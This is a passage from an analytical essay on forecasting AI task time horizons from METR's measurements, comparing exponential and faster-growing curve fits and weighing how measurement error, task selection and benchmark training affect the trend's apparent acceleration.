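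The dates are hard to compare with METR's latest result, because METR's figure is for the best public model, while Moss's curves describe the average tested model released on a given date. If the 27-hour horizon of November 2026 keeps doubling every 3.6 months, it reaches a month of work in about September 2027, before the straight line's interval begins. That early arrival could reflect the gap between the best and average models rather than the shape of the trend.

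Moss also calculated dates for 80% success, which led to a dispute about what the 80% horizon means. It can be the task length at which a model has an 80% chance of completing a task of average difficulty for that length, or a task picked at random from all those of that length. The second definition is stricter, because unusually hard tasks lower the success rate more than easy ones raise it. In Moss's model, Claude Opus 4.5 had a horizon of about 110 minutes under the first definition and five minutes under the second. METR's own figure was 42 minutes. Thomas Kwa replied that METR's method is closer to the second definition. A statistician who works with METR had used that definition in a similar model and got horizons about twice METR's, which suggests that Moss's low figure depends on modelling choices.

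The gap affects the forecasts less than its size suggests. Moving from the lenient definition to the strict one delays the 125-year date by 20 months on the straight line and 10 months on the quadratic.

### What the equal scores mean

All four shapes predicted METR's results about equally well. Moss used leave-one-out scoring, which hides one result, predicts it from the others and takes the logarithm of the probability that the model gave to what actually happened. Added up over all the results, the scores of the four shapes differed by at most about six points. Their Brier scores, which average the squared error of the predicted probabilities, were all 0.067. (Always answering 50% would score 0.25.)

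This is weaker evidence than it looks, because the scores barely test the curve over time. Suppose the hidden result is o3's attempt at one task. The model can already estimate o3's ability from its results on the other tasks, and it allows each AI to be above or below the trend, so whether the trend is straight or curved makes almost no difference to the prediction. Four shapes could tie on this test even if one of them was much better at forecasting new AIs.

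A harder test withholds every AI released after some date. Epoch AI's comparison of eight curves did this, and several curves that bend upwards were nearly tied there too. Together, the two tests are fairly strong evidence that the results up to early 2026 can't identify the curve's shape.

They do not make the shapes equally likely. By Bayes' rule,

$$\frac{P(A\mid\text{data})}{P(B\mid\text{data})}=\frac{P(A)}{P(B)}\times\frac{P(\text{data}\mid A)}{P(\text{data}\mid B)}$$

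The first fraction on the right is the prior, the forecaster's view before seeing the data. If two shapes explain the data equally well, the last fraction is one, and a forecaster who started out thinking one shape three times as likely as the other should still think so. When the data barely distinguish the shapes, the forecaster has to rely mostly on arguments about what long tasks require.

The clearest case is the singularity curve that Moss also fitted, which reaches infinity on an unknown date. The estimate of that date hardly moved from the prior, so someone who had expected a singularity in 2029 or 2040 would still expect it in the same year after seeing the data.

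By a rough calculation, choosing between a singularity in December 2029 and one in December 2035 would require knowing the doubling time in late 2023 to within a few weeks. On a hyperbola, the doubling time falls linearly to zero at the singularity. If it was 4.3 months in December 2025, Moss's estimate for the straight-line model, it must have been 6.5 months in December 2023 for the earlier singularity and 5.2 months for the later one. Moss's interval is 3.7 to 5.1 months even for the average doubling time over the whole period.

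The fitted power law bends upwards, so Moss found no support for growth slower than exponential. However, a one-off rise in the pace of growth could produce the same bend.

The priors need more scrutiny than they have had. AI coding tools chose the priors in Moss's model, and Moss thought they looked reasonable but did not check how much different ones would change the results. The choice of priors probably matters little for quantities that the data constrain well, such as the recent doubling time, but it could matter a good deal for the dates in 2030 and beyond.

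### The models of 2019 to 2023

Kwa objected that Moss had left out METR's oldest results, which exist only on TH1. He guessed that the best fits over the whole period since 2019 would be the straight line and a power law that bends only slightly upwards.

The objection is strong because a bend is much easier to detect in a longer record. A quadratic that speeds up noticeably between 2023 and 2025 must rise much more slowly before 2023, and the time horizons of older models may not fit that.

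Moss merged the two sets of results and fitted all four shapes again. The scores moved closer together, with at most about three points between them. That doesn't refute Kwa, since these scores are as insensitive to the trend as the earlier ones. The more useful finding was that the models before Claude 3.5 Sonnet put a visible kink in the record, which a single smooth curve struggles to follow. (Part of the kink may come from the time scale, since Nguyen and Fithian find that tasks get little harder for AIs between two and 30 minutes.)

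Moss never fitted two straight lines that meet, which is the natural candidate for a record with a kink and may suit the full record best. Moss considered putting the break at about the time of o1, but the fits take a long time to run. The comparison leaves forecasters with an awkward choice about the older AI models. If they keep them, every smooth curve fits badly somewhere, and a curve that bends to follow the kink will keep bending in the forecast. Dropping them, as Moss prefers, leaves less than three years of results.

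### An exponential against a hyperbola

*Is METR Underestimating LLM Time Horizons?* compares the two curves at the centre of the AI 2027 dispute. It uses the Akaike information criterion (AIC), which rewards a close fit and charges for each extra parameter:

$$\text{AIC}=2k-2\ln L,\qquad w_i=\frac{e^{-\text{AIC}_i/2}}{\sum_j e^{-\text{AIC}_j/2}}$$

Here *k* is the number of parameters and *L* is the probability of the data under the best-fitting version of the curve. The weights *w* add up to one, and the comparison also corrects for small samples. For METR's 50% horizon, the exponential gets a weight of 0.55 and the hyperbola 0.45.

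The two curves are nearly tied. The data are more than twice as probable under the hyperbola, but the penalty for its third parameter removes that advantage. In April 2025, Lifland gave constant and shrinking doubling times a 45% probability each. If he had treated the weights as the strength of the evidence, he would have moved to about 50% and 40%.

The same analysis strongly favours the hyperbola for a different quantity, the task length up to which an AI is more reliable than the people METR timed. If the log-odds of success are *α* − *β* ln *t* for both the AI and the people, the two curves cross at

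$$\ln H=\frac{\alpha_{\text{AI}}-\alpha_{\text{human}}}{\beta_{\text{AI}}-\beta_{\text{human}}}$$

This horizon becomes infinite when the AI's success rate falls no faster than people's as tasks get longer, much as in Kokotajlo's toy model. The horizon doubled every 1.9 months, and the hyperbola gets a weight of 0.99.

The result is much less solid than 0.99 suggests. The analysis leaves out GPT-2 and GPT-3, with the warning that the weights are sensitive to which models are included. The horizon itself also depends too much on one assumption about human performance to show the shape of the trend yet. When METR published its result for Claude Opus 4.5, this horizon jumped from 440 minutes for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max to 444 billion minutes. The people METR timed succeed on about 22% of 16-hour tasks, according to the curve fitted to their results. If better-motivated people would manage 50%, Opus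 4.5's horizon is 36 minutes, slightly below GPT-5.1-Codex-Max's 39 minutes.

One would expect this contrast from Kokotajlo's argument for a singularity, which compares AIs with people. The hyperbola has no advantage on METR's own horizon.

### From weights to dates

A forecaster who can't identify the curve's shape can still average over the possibilities. The next table averages Moss's mean dates at 50% success, giving the straight line the stated weight and splitting the rest equally between the quadratic and the power law.

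| Weight on the straight line | One month | 125 years |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | August 2028 | April 2032 |
| 50% | April 2028 | May 2031 |
| 10% | December 2027 | May 2030 |

Going from near-certainty that growth is exponential to near-certainty that it isn't moves the forecast date for a one-month time horizon by only eight months. That is less than the width of the date's interval under any one curve shape, so people who disagree about the curve have little reason to disagree about this milestone. The same change moves the date for a 125-year horizon by almost two years.

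Moss works through a similar case for 80% success. If the quadratic and the power law are weighted equally, the time horizon reaches 125 years in about June 2030 under the lenient definition of success and about April 2031 under the strict one.

Both calculations leave out the saturating curve, which fits as well as the others. If that curve is given more than a negligible probability, an average date no longer makes sense, because under it AI will almost certainly never reach a 125-year horizon. A forecaster who gives it a 20% probability can be at most about 80% sure that AI will ever reach that horizon. Their median date is the one by which the other three curves together give a 62.5% chance of reaching it.

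### What further results could show

Measuring more AI models will help, but sharp curves will be much easier to detect than gentle ones. The next table shows how much the horizon would grow during 2027 on each of the April 2025 curves from the mathematics section, and at the current measured pace.

| Curve | Doublings in 2027 | Growth in the horizon |
|---|---|---|
| Constant 3.6 months | 3.3 | 10 times |
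| Power law | 3.7 | 13 times |
| Quadratic | 4.0 | 16 times |
| Double exponential | 4.5 | 23 times |
| Hyperbola (AI 2027) | 6.2 | 74 times |

METR's interval for the doubling time of the 2023 to 2025 models, 107 to 161 days, is about as wide as one would expect if each model's horizon had an independent error of 0.8 doublings. With errors of that size, data from eight new frontier models spread over 2027 would give the year's growth to within about 1.7 doublings. If the doubling time stays at 3.6 months, that should be enough to rule out the AI 2027 hyperbola, but none of the other curves. Data from 16 models over two years would give the growth over the whole period to within about 1.3 doublings. By then the double exponential and the quadratic would also have diverged enough from the 3.6-month trend to be ruled out, but the power law would not.

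Even this is optimistic, because it assumes the constant pace is known. A constant doubling time of three months would match the quadratic's growth in 2027 exactly. Telling the two apart would require detecting a rise in the pace from one year to the next, but the quadratic grows by only about 0.7 more doublings in 2028 than in 2027, a difference too small to detect with eight models a year.

The errors aren't all independent either. Errors shared by all models do little harm here, but errors that affect only the newest models can change the shape of the trend. METR found that reasonable alternatives to its logistic curve lower the 50% horizons of recent models by up to 35%, or 0.6 doublings, which could remove much of a slight upward bend. The human times for most of the longest tasks are also only estimates. METR (2026), in its January note on the limits of the measure, accepts that a consistent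 error in those estimates could distort the apparent acceleration of 2025.

Timing people on long tasks would address that last problem, and Moss also wanted the individual human times in place of the averages. But the curves differ most clearly at task lengths where such timings are hardest to get. At the current pace, a 27-hour horizon would grow to about 270 hours within a year, and TH1.1 has no task longer than 30 hours. All the timed human attempts behind the original suite took 2,529 hours in total, which is enough time for nine attempts at a 270-hour task.

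## How the tasks and the time scale affect the trend's shape

The tasks and the units can produce an apparent acceleration even when AIs improve steadily. It depends on how the measurement error varies with task length. Let *x* be the logarithm of an AI's true time horizon and *y* = *g*(*x*) the logarithm of the horizon that METR's tasks would give it. Then

$$\frac{dy}{dt}=g'(x)\,\frac{dx}{dt},\qquad \frac{d^2y}{dt^2}=g'(x)\,\frac{d^2x}{dt^2}+g''(x)\left(\frac{dx}{dt}\right)^2$$

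If every estimate of how long a task takes humans is wrong by the same factor, only the level of the trend changes. If the error grows by the same percentage with each doubling of task length, the measured doubling time is wrong, but a trend that is straight on a log scale stays straight. An error that grows unevenly with task length, for example only among the longest tasks, can make a straight trend look curved. So can an error that changes over calendar time, for instance if companies begin training their models on tasks like METR's.

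### A flat stretch between two and 30 minutes

METR's method assumes that each doubling of human time makes a task harder for AIs by the same amount. Nguyen and Fithian dropped this assumption and reanalyzed the results of 26 AIs on the 228 tasks of TH1.1. They replaced the straight line relating human time to difficulty for AIs with a spline, a flexible curve made of smoothly joined pieces. The spline was close to straight over most of the range but nearly flat between two and 30 minutes, which means that AIs, on average, found 30-minute tasks barely harder than two-minute ones. Going from a three-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold gains.

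To check that the spline wasn't just fitting noise, they split the 79 task families into five groups and predicted each group from the other four. Their two spline models scored better than a version of METR's curve on all 12 measures of accuracy they tried. Most of the improvement came from AIs with horizons between 2 and 15 minutes.

If *f* is the conversion from log human time to difficulty, and *a* is an AI's ability on the same scale, the horizon is the length at which *f*(*x*) = *a*. It therefore grows at the rate

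$$\frac{dx}{dt}=\frac{da/dt}{f'(x)}$$

and where *f* is nearly flat, a small gain in ability adds a lot to the horizon. Suppose ability rises steadily, the horizon normally doubles every seven months, and *f* is a quarter as steep between two and 30 minutes as elsewhere. The horizon then crosses those 3.9 doublings in about seven months instead of 27, and afterwards returns to its old pace. A curve fitted to the years up to the crossing would look superexponential, and one fitted to the years after it would look like a slowdown.

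Nguyen and Fithian don't discuss what the flat stretch means for acceleration. The dates don't support using it to explain part of the bend in METR's trend. On TH1, GPT-4 had a horizon of 5.4 minutes in March 2023 and o1 had one of 39 minutes in December 2024. Horizons therefore doubled about every seven months, the old pace, while AIs were crossing the flat stretch. Growth sped up later, above 30 minutes, where the spline is close to a straight line again.

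METR's figures show no spurt because its method draws a straight line through the flat stretch. Nguyen and Fithian also plotted the ability scores from their fuller model before converting them into hours. After rescaling, these scores nearly match the logarithms of METR's horizons (R² of 0.996), so the bend in METR's published trend is mostly a bend in ability as this model measures it. The kink Moss noticed in the older results is therefore less likely to be an artefact of the time scale.

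The correction does matter for measuring horizons in real hours. It should lower the horizons of AIs near the bottom of the flat stretch, raise those of AIs near the top, and barely change those of the strongest AIs. Corrected horizons would then rise faster than METR's during 2023 and 2024 and a little more slowly since. This too is an inference from the paper. If it is right, it slightly weakens the case that the curve was still bending upwards in 2025.

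### Few long tasks, with uncertain lengths

The problem for tasks above 30 minutes is a shortage of data. METR had no usable human timing for 29% of the tasks in TH1.1, mostly longer ones, and used an expert's estimate instead. In its March note on modelling assumptions, METR calculated that 80% of individual human timings are within a factor of about three of a task's true length, and 80% of expert estimates are within a factor of four.

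Running an AI eight times on each task doesn't make up for having few tasks. Nguyen and Fithian calculate that if repeated attempts were independent, an AI would pass every time or fail every time on about 60% of tasks. The actual share is 83%, so the second to eighth attempts at a long task add rather little information beyond the first.

To bracket a model's ability, METR needs tasks that the model fails as well as tasks that it passes, as Understanding AI explains. Claude Opus 4.6 solved some of the hardest tasks in the suite. METR calculates its confidence intervals by repeatedly resampling the task families, tasks and attempts and refitting the curve. When a sample leaves out several of the long tasks that Opus 4.6 fails, few failures remain to limit the estimate, and the fitted horizon rises sharply. The resulting interval of 5.3 to 66 hours covers about 13 months of progress at the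 3.6-month doubling time. David Rein of METR described the measurement as "extremely noisy."

Wide intervals don't bend the trend in any particular direction. But the newest models are at the end of the trend, where a single high or low point most affects whether a fitted curve turns upwards.

Errors in the estimates of how long tasks take humans could distort the trend more systematically. ErnestScribbler carried the uncertainty about these times through the whole calculation, which widened the intervals for the horizons by 14% but barely changed the doubling time.

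The doubling time is stable because the task lengths cover a wide range. METR's January note puts the range at a factor of roughly 10,000, or about 13 doublings. If the human times were right for the shortest tasks and double the true value for the longest, with the error growing evenly in between, the measured trend would have 14 doublings instead of 13, and the doubling time would be only about 7% too short.

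ErnestScribbler couldn't test whether stronger people worked on the harder tasks, but the same reasoning limits any resulting bias. Stronger people finish sooner, so METR would have recorded the hard tasks as shorter than they are for a typical professional. That would make recent horizons too low and the measured doubling time too long. AIs would then have been improving faster than METR's trend implies, the opposite of what most critics suspect.

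This reassurance applies to the slope since 2019 but not to the recent acceleration, which depends on a much narrower range of task lengths. On TH1.1, the best horizon rose from 60 minutes for Claude 3.7 Sonnet to 320 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5 in nine months, doubling every 3.7 months. If METR estimated the one-hour tasks correctly but overestimated the length of the five-hour tasks by a factor of two, Opus 4.5's true horizon would be 160 minutes and the doubling time would be 6.4 months, eliminating almost all of the acceleration. If the five-hour tasks actually took twice as long as METR estimated, the doubling time would be 2.6 months.

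METR's task lengths may be wrong in both directions. In noisy data the most extreme values are usually exaggerated, so some of METR's longest tasks are probably shorter than their labels. But METR also leaves failed human attempts out of its averages, on the grounds that people often failed for irrelevant reasons. This could make some labels too short, because someone giving up after six hours is some evidence that the task takes longer than that. Timing more people on long tasks would do more to resolve this than any reanalysis of the existing timings.

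### METR's tests of its own assumptions

In the March note, METR concentrated on Opus 4.6, whose horizon was closest to the end of the suite and so depended most on modelling choices. Oddly, when METR changed the data so that Opus 4.6 passed every attempt at tasks shorter than 15 minutes, its 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to nine.

The logistic curve used to estimate time horizons predicts almost certain success on very easy tasks, so a few careless failures on them make the fitted curve shallower. With no tasks longer than 30 hours to constrain the fit, the shallower curve crosses 50% at too long a task length. Removing the careless failures improves the agent's record but makes the curve steeper, which shortens the 50% horizon and nearly doubles the 80% horizon.

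METR tried about ten other ways of relating success to task length, including curves that allow for occasional failures on easy tasks. A logistic curve with one slope shared by all AIs was the best at predicting results on task families not used to fit it.

Noise in the human times is harder to deal with, because nobody can rerun the analysis with the true task lengths. METR used SIMEX (simulate and extrapolate), adding noise to the task lengths, measuring how much the horizons grew, and extrapolating back to estimate the horizons without noise. This cut the horizon for Opus 4.6 by 36%. METR has little confidence in the exact figure and can't rule out anything from no reduction to one of about 60%.

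The next table shows the main changes. The last column gives the doubling time from Claude 3.7 Sonnet to Opus 4.6, released a little over 11 months later, with Claude 3.7 Sonnet's horizon held at an hour. Holding it fixed is roughly right because these changes affected most older models much less.

| Change to METR's method | Opus 4.6's 50% horizon | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| None | 12 hours | 3.2 months |
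| No task longer than eight hours | 10 to 11 hours | 3.4 months |
| Passes on everything under 15 minutes | 9 hours | 3.6 months |
| Correction for noisy human times | 7.6 hours | 3.9 months |
| Only tasks that aren't public | 7.2 hours | 4.0 months |
| Non-public tasks and noise correction | 5.3 hours | 4.7 months |

Every change lowers the newest model's time horizon more than the older models', so together the changes flatten the upward bend. Even in the bottom row, the doubling time is still well below the old seven months. But the gap between 3.2 and 4.7 months is larger than the fall in doubling time that the 10% rule predicts for a whole year. Opus 4.6's result looked like a sign of further acceleration when METR first published it, but it no longer does under reasonable changes in method.

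METR thinks these choices matter less than which tasks happened to be in the suite. Its intervals already include the uncertainty from task selection, and nearly all the alternative horizons in the note are inside the published interval for Opus 4.6.

### Fourteen tasks and public topics

For much of 2025 the best models had horizons between one and four hours. The LessWrong user shash42 pointed out in *How to game the METR plot* (2025) that only 14 of METR's tasks were in that range, and that their topics were public. A company could therefore raise its model's horizon by training on those topics, perhaps without meaning to. The range spans two doublings, with about seven tasks in each, so a model that learns a handful of these tasks can appear to be several months ahead.

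Having few tasks mainly adds noise to the measured time horizon. Training AIs on the topics those tasks cover is a bigger problem, because it raises the measured horizon more than it raises general ability. If companies have always done this to the same degree, the measured horizons are too long, but their growth rate may be right. The trend would bend upwards if companies began doing this around 2024, but that bend would have little to do with AIs getting better at software work in general.

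METR has tested whether leaked solutions inflate its time horizons. About 15% of TH1.1's tasks have public instructions and solutions, and leaving them out usually changes a model's 50% horizon by no more than 5% or 10%. The exception is Opus 4.6, whose horizon drops by 40%, almost entirely because of RE-Bench. Opus 4.6 averaged more than 95% on four of its research-engineering problems, compared with 25% for Opus 4.5. Anthropic told METR that it hadn't trained on any of the public tasks, and simple checks found no sign that the model had memorised them. METR suspects that Opus 4.6 is just very good at optimisation problems. This is a plausible answer to the charge of leaked solutions, but the comparison wouldn't detect training on the published topics, because that would improve results on the private tasks too.

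The same post also argues more broadly that METR's choice of a logistic curve almost guarantees a straight line on a logarithmic scale. On this view, each new model solves a few more tasks, and under the logistic fit each extra task multiplies the horizon by a fixed factor.

That describes the arithmetic fairly well but overstates the logistic curve's role. METR staff replaced the curve with other functions, including a deliberately crude one, and the exponential trend remained. They think the trend appears because task lengths are spread roughly evenly on a logarithmic scale and AIs' overall scores have risen at a roughly steady rate. METR chose the spread of lengths but not the steady rise in scores, and scores could have stalled or jumped instead.

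### Whether any scale of ability is linear

Even with a perfect set of tasks, the size of the gap between two AIs would depend on the units, although a test can show which one is better. Any rescaling that keeps the AIs in the same order fits their passes and fails equally well. As the second derivative at the start of this section shows, a rescaling can add a bend to the trend or remove one. METR's plot therefore cannot show whether AI ability is accelerating in an absolute sense.

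*Is METR Underestimating LLM Time Horizons?* compares two measures built from the same human timings. Over the same period, METR's 50% horizon doubled every 6.8 months, while the horizon measured against people doubled every 1.9 months.

Forecasters can answer part of this objection. Human time is a meaningful measure in itself, and a forecast of when AIs will complete month-long tasks doesn't require hours to be proportional to ability. The objection is more damaging to the assumption that the trend will keep its present shape, because there is no general reason for progress to look straight or smoothly curved when plotted in human hours.

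The assumption that tasks get harder at the same rate with each doubling in length matters most beyond the range of the existing tasks. Nguyen and Fithian see no reason why it should hold for tasks longer than a day. Their conversion curve could flatten again or become unusually steep.

Cotra gives a reason why *f* might flatten. Several people can't usefully divide the work of debugging one failing test, because each step depends on what the last one revealed. A month-long software project is much easier to divide, and a project of several person-years nearly always needs dividing. If every large project divided cleanly into short tasks, an AI that could reliably complete 80-hour tasks could take on a project of any size, with some copies planning the work and others carrying it out. In the formula above, *f*′ would fall to zero, and the horizon would become infinite while ability rose at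 its ordinary pace. This gives a concrete mechanism for Kokotajlo's argument about missing skills.

Cotra doubts that it would fully work, because dividing a six-month project so cleanly that nobody needs to understand the whole might itself be a two-month task. The January note adds that most months-long human work involves collaboration, while METR's tasks are all self-contained. Nobody knows whether an AI with a three-year horizon could replace a person on a three-year project with a manager's normal feedback, or do the whole project alone. Extending the curve to Lifland's 125 years therefore takes it to lengths where the scale has no agreed meaning.

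### Clean tasks and messy work

METR's tasks have clear instructions and a program that scores the result, and much real work has neither. In *Against the METR Graph* (2026), which is among the best-known criticisms, Nathan Witkin argues that the tasks are unrealistic and that many of the human times are little better than guesses. METR concedes much of this in its January note. Its tasks need little background knowledge, and it mostly writes tasks that models can't do yet but might manage within a year or two. Companies can also train models on any task that a program can score. To keep such tasks from overstating real-world ability, METR would have to make them more realistic than the companies' own training tasks.

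These criticisms mainly concern the trend's level. Whether they also affect its slope depends on how fast AIs improve at messier work. Kwa and colleagues rated their tasks for messiness and found that AIs did worse on the messier ones but improved on them at a similar rate. METR later extended the method to other fields, including self-driving and scientific questions. Each result was noisy, but together they suggested a similar trend.

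Witkin replies on the news site Transformer that the other benchmarks share METR's faults: annotators often guessed the task lengths, the tasks have similar problems of realism, and companies train hard for all of them. Agreement among measurements with the same errors is weak support. This is a good reply about the slope, because companies have trained for benchmarks of every kind, and if they have done so increasingly, all the trends would steepen together.

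Horizons vary greatly between fields. According to the January note, horizons in mathematics are close to those in software, but Claude Sonnet 4.5's horizon for making coffee in the real world was about two minutes. In some fields, human time hardly predicts success, which makes a horizon and its doubling time close to meaningless. METR found this with questions about videos, and Nguyen and Fithian cite a 2026 study by Mertens and colleagues that found only a weak relationship between human time and success across a broad range of paid work. On SWE-Lancer, a benchmark of freelance programming jobs, OpenAI found that models were no more likely to fail at the better-paid jobs, and METR says in its note that it cannot explain this.

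Naam challenges the slope most directly. He finds that the 80%-reliability time horizon for real work inside OpenAI grew far more slowly between June and October 2026 than extrapolations from METR's results. He calculates that the extrapolated horizon was 26.7 hours by September, 133 times OpenAI's figure, which implies that OpenAI's figure was about 12 minutes.

Much of that gap comes from the extrapolation. METR's November result implies an 80% horizon of very roughly 2.5 to 6.8 hours, which is 12 to 34 times OpenAI's figure. That difference is still very large, but much smaller than 133-fold. Some of the remainder may come from tasks that nobody could have completed, an objection that Naam discusses. If 15% of the tasks are impossible, an AI must succeed on 94% of the possible ones to succeed on 80% of them all. On METR's curve with a *β* of 1, this makes its 80% horizon four times shorter.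 A constant share of impossible tasks would shorten the horizons without changing their doubling time, so it can't explain slower growth. If the slow growth at OpenAI continues, and other companies report the same, METR's trend will be a poor guide to how quickly AI is taking over research, but four months at one company is too little to establish that.

There is good reason to expect slower growth on such work, because reinforcement learning needs a clear and fairly quick signal of success, and the results of choosing a research direction are slow to arrive and hard to judge. Epoch AI warns that the acceleration it found may not extend to tasks whose answers are hard to check. In that case, the acceleration in METR's trend would be real but limited to work like METR's tasks.

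In METR's November update, Kinniment and colleagues tried to measure some of the work that is harder to verify. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), a summary of reporting by MIT Technology Review, models had to design new AI evaluations, and METR's researchers graded them and found none useful. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

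Models are improving at tasks that require judgement, though. On evaluation design, METR rated the models of a year earlier "clearly below the bar" and newer ones, such as Claude Opus 5.5, "borderline above the bar". These grades rank models but don't yield a doubling time, so they can't show whether progress on judgement is exponential, faster or slower. Matt Putz, one of the update's contributors, expects trends on hard-to-check tasks to remain difficult to establish.
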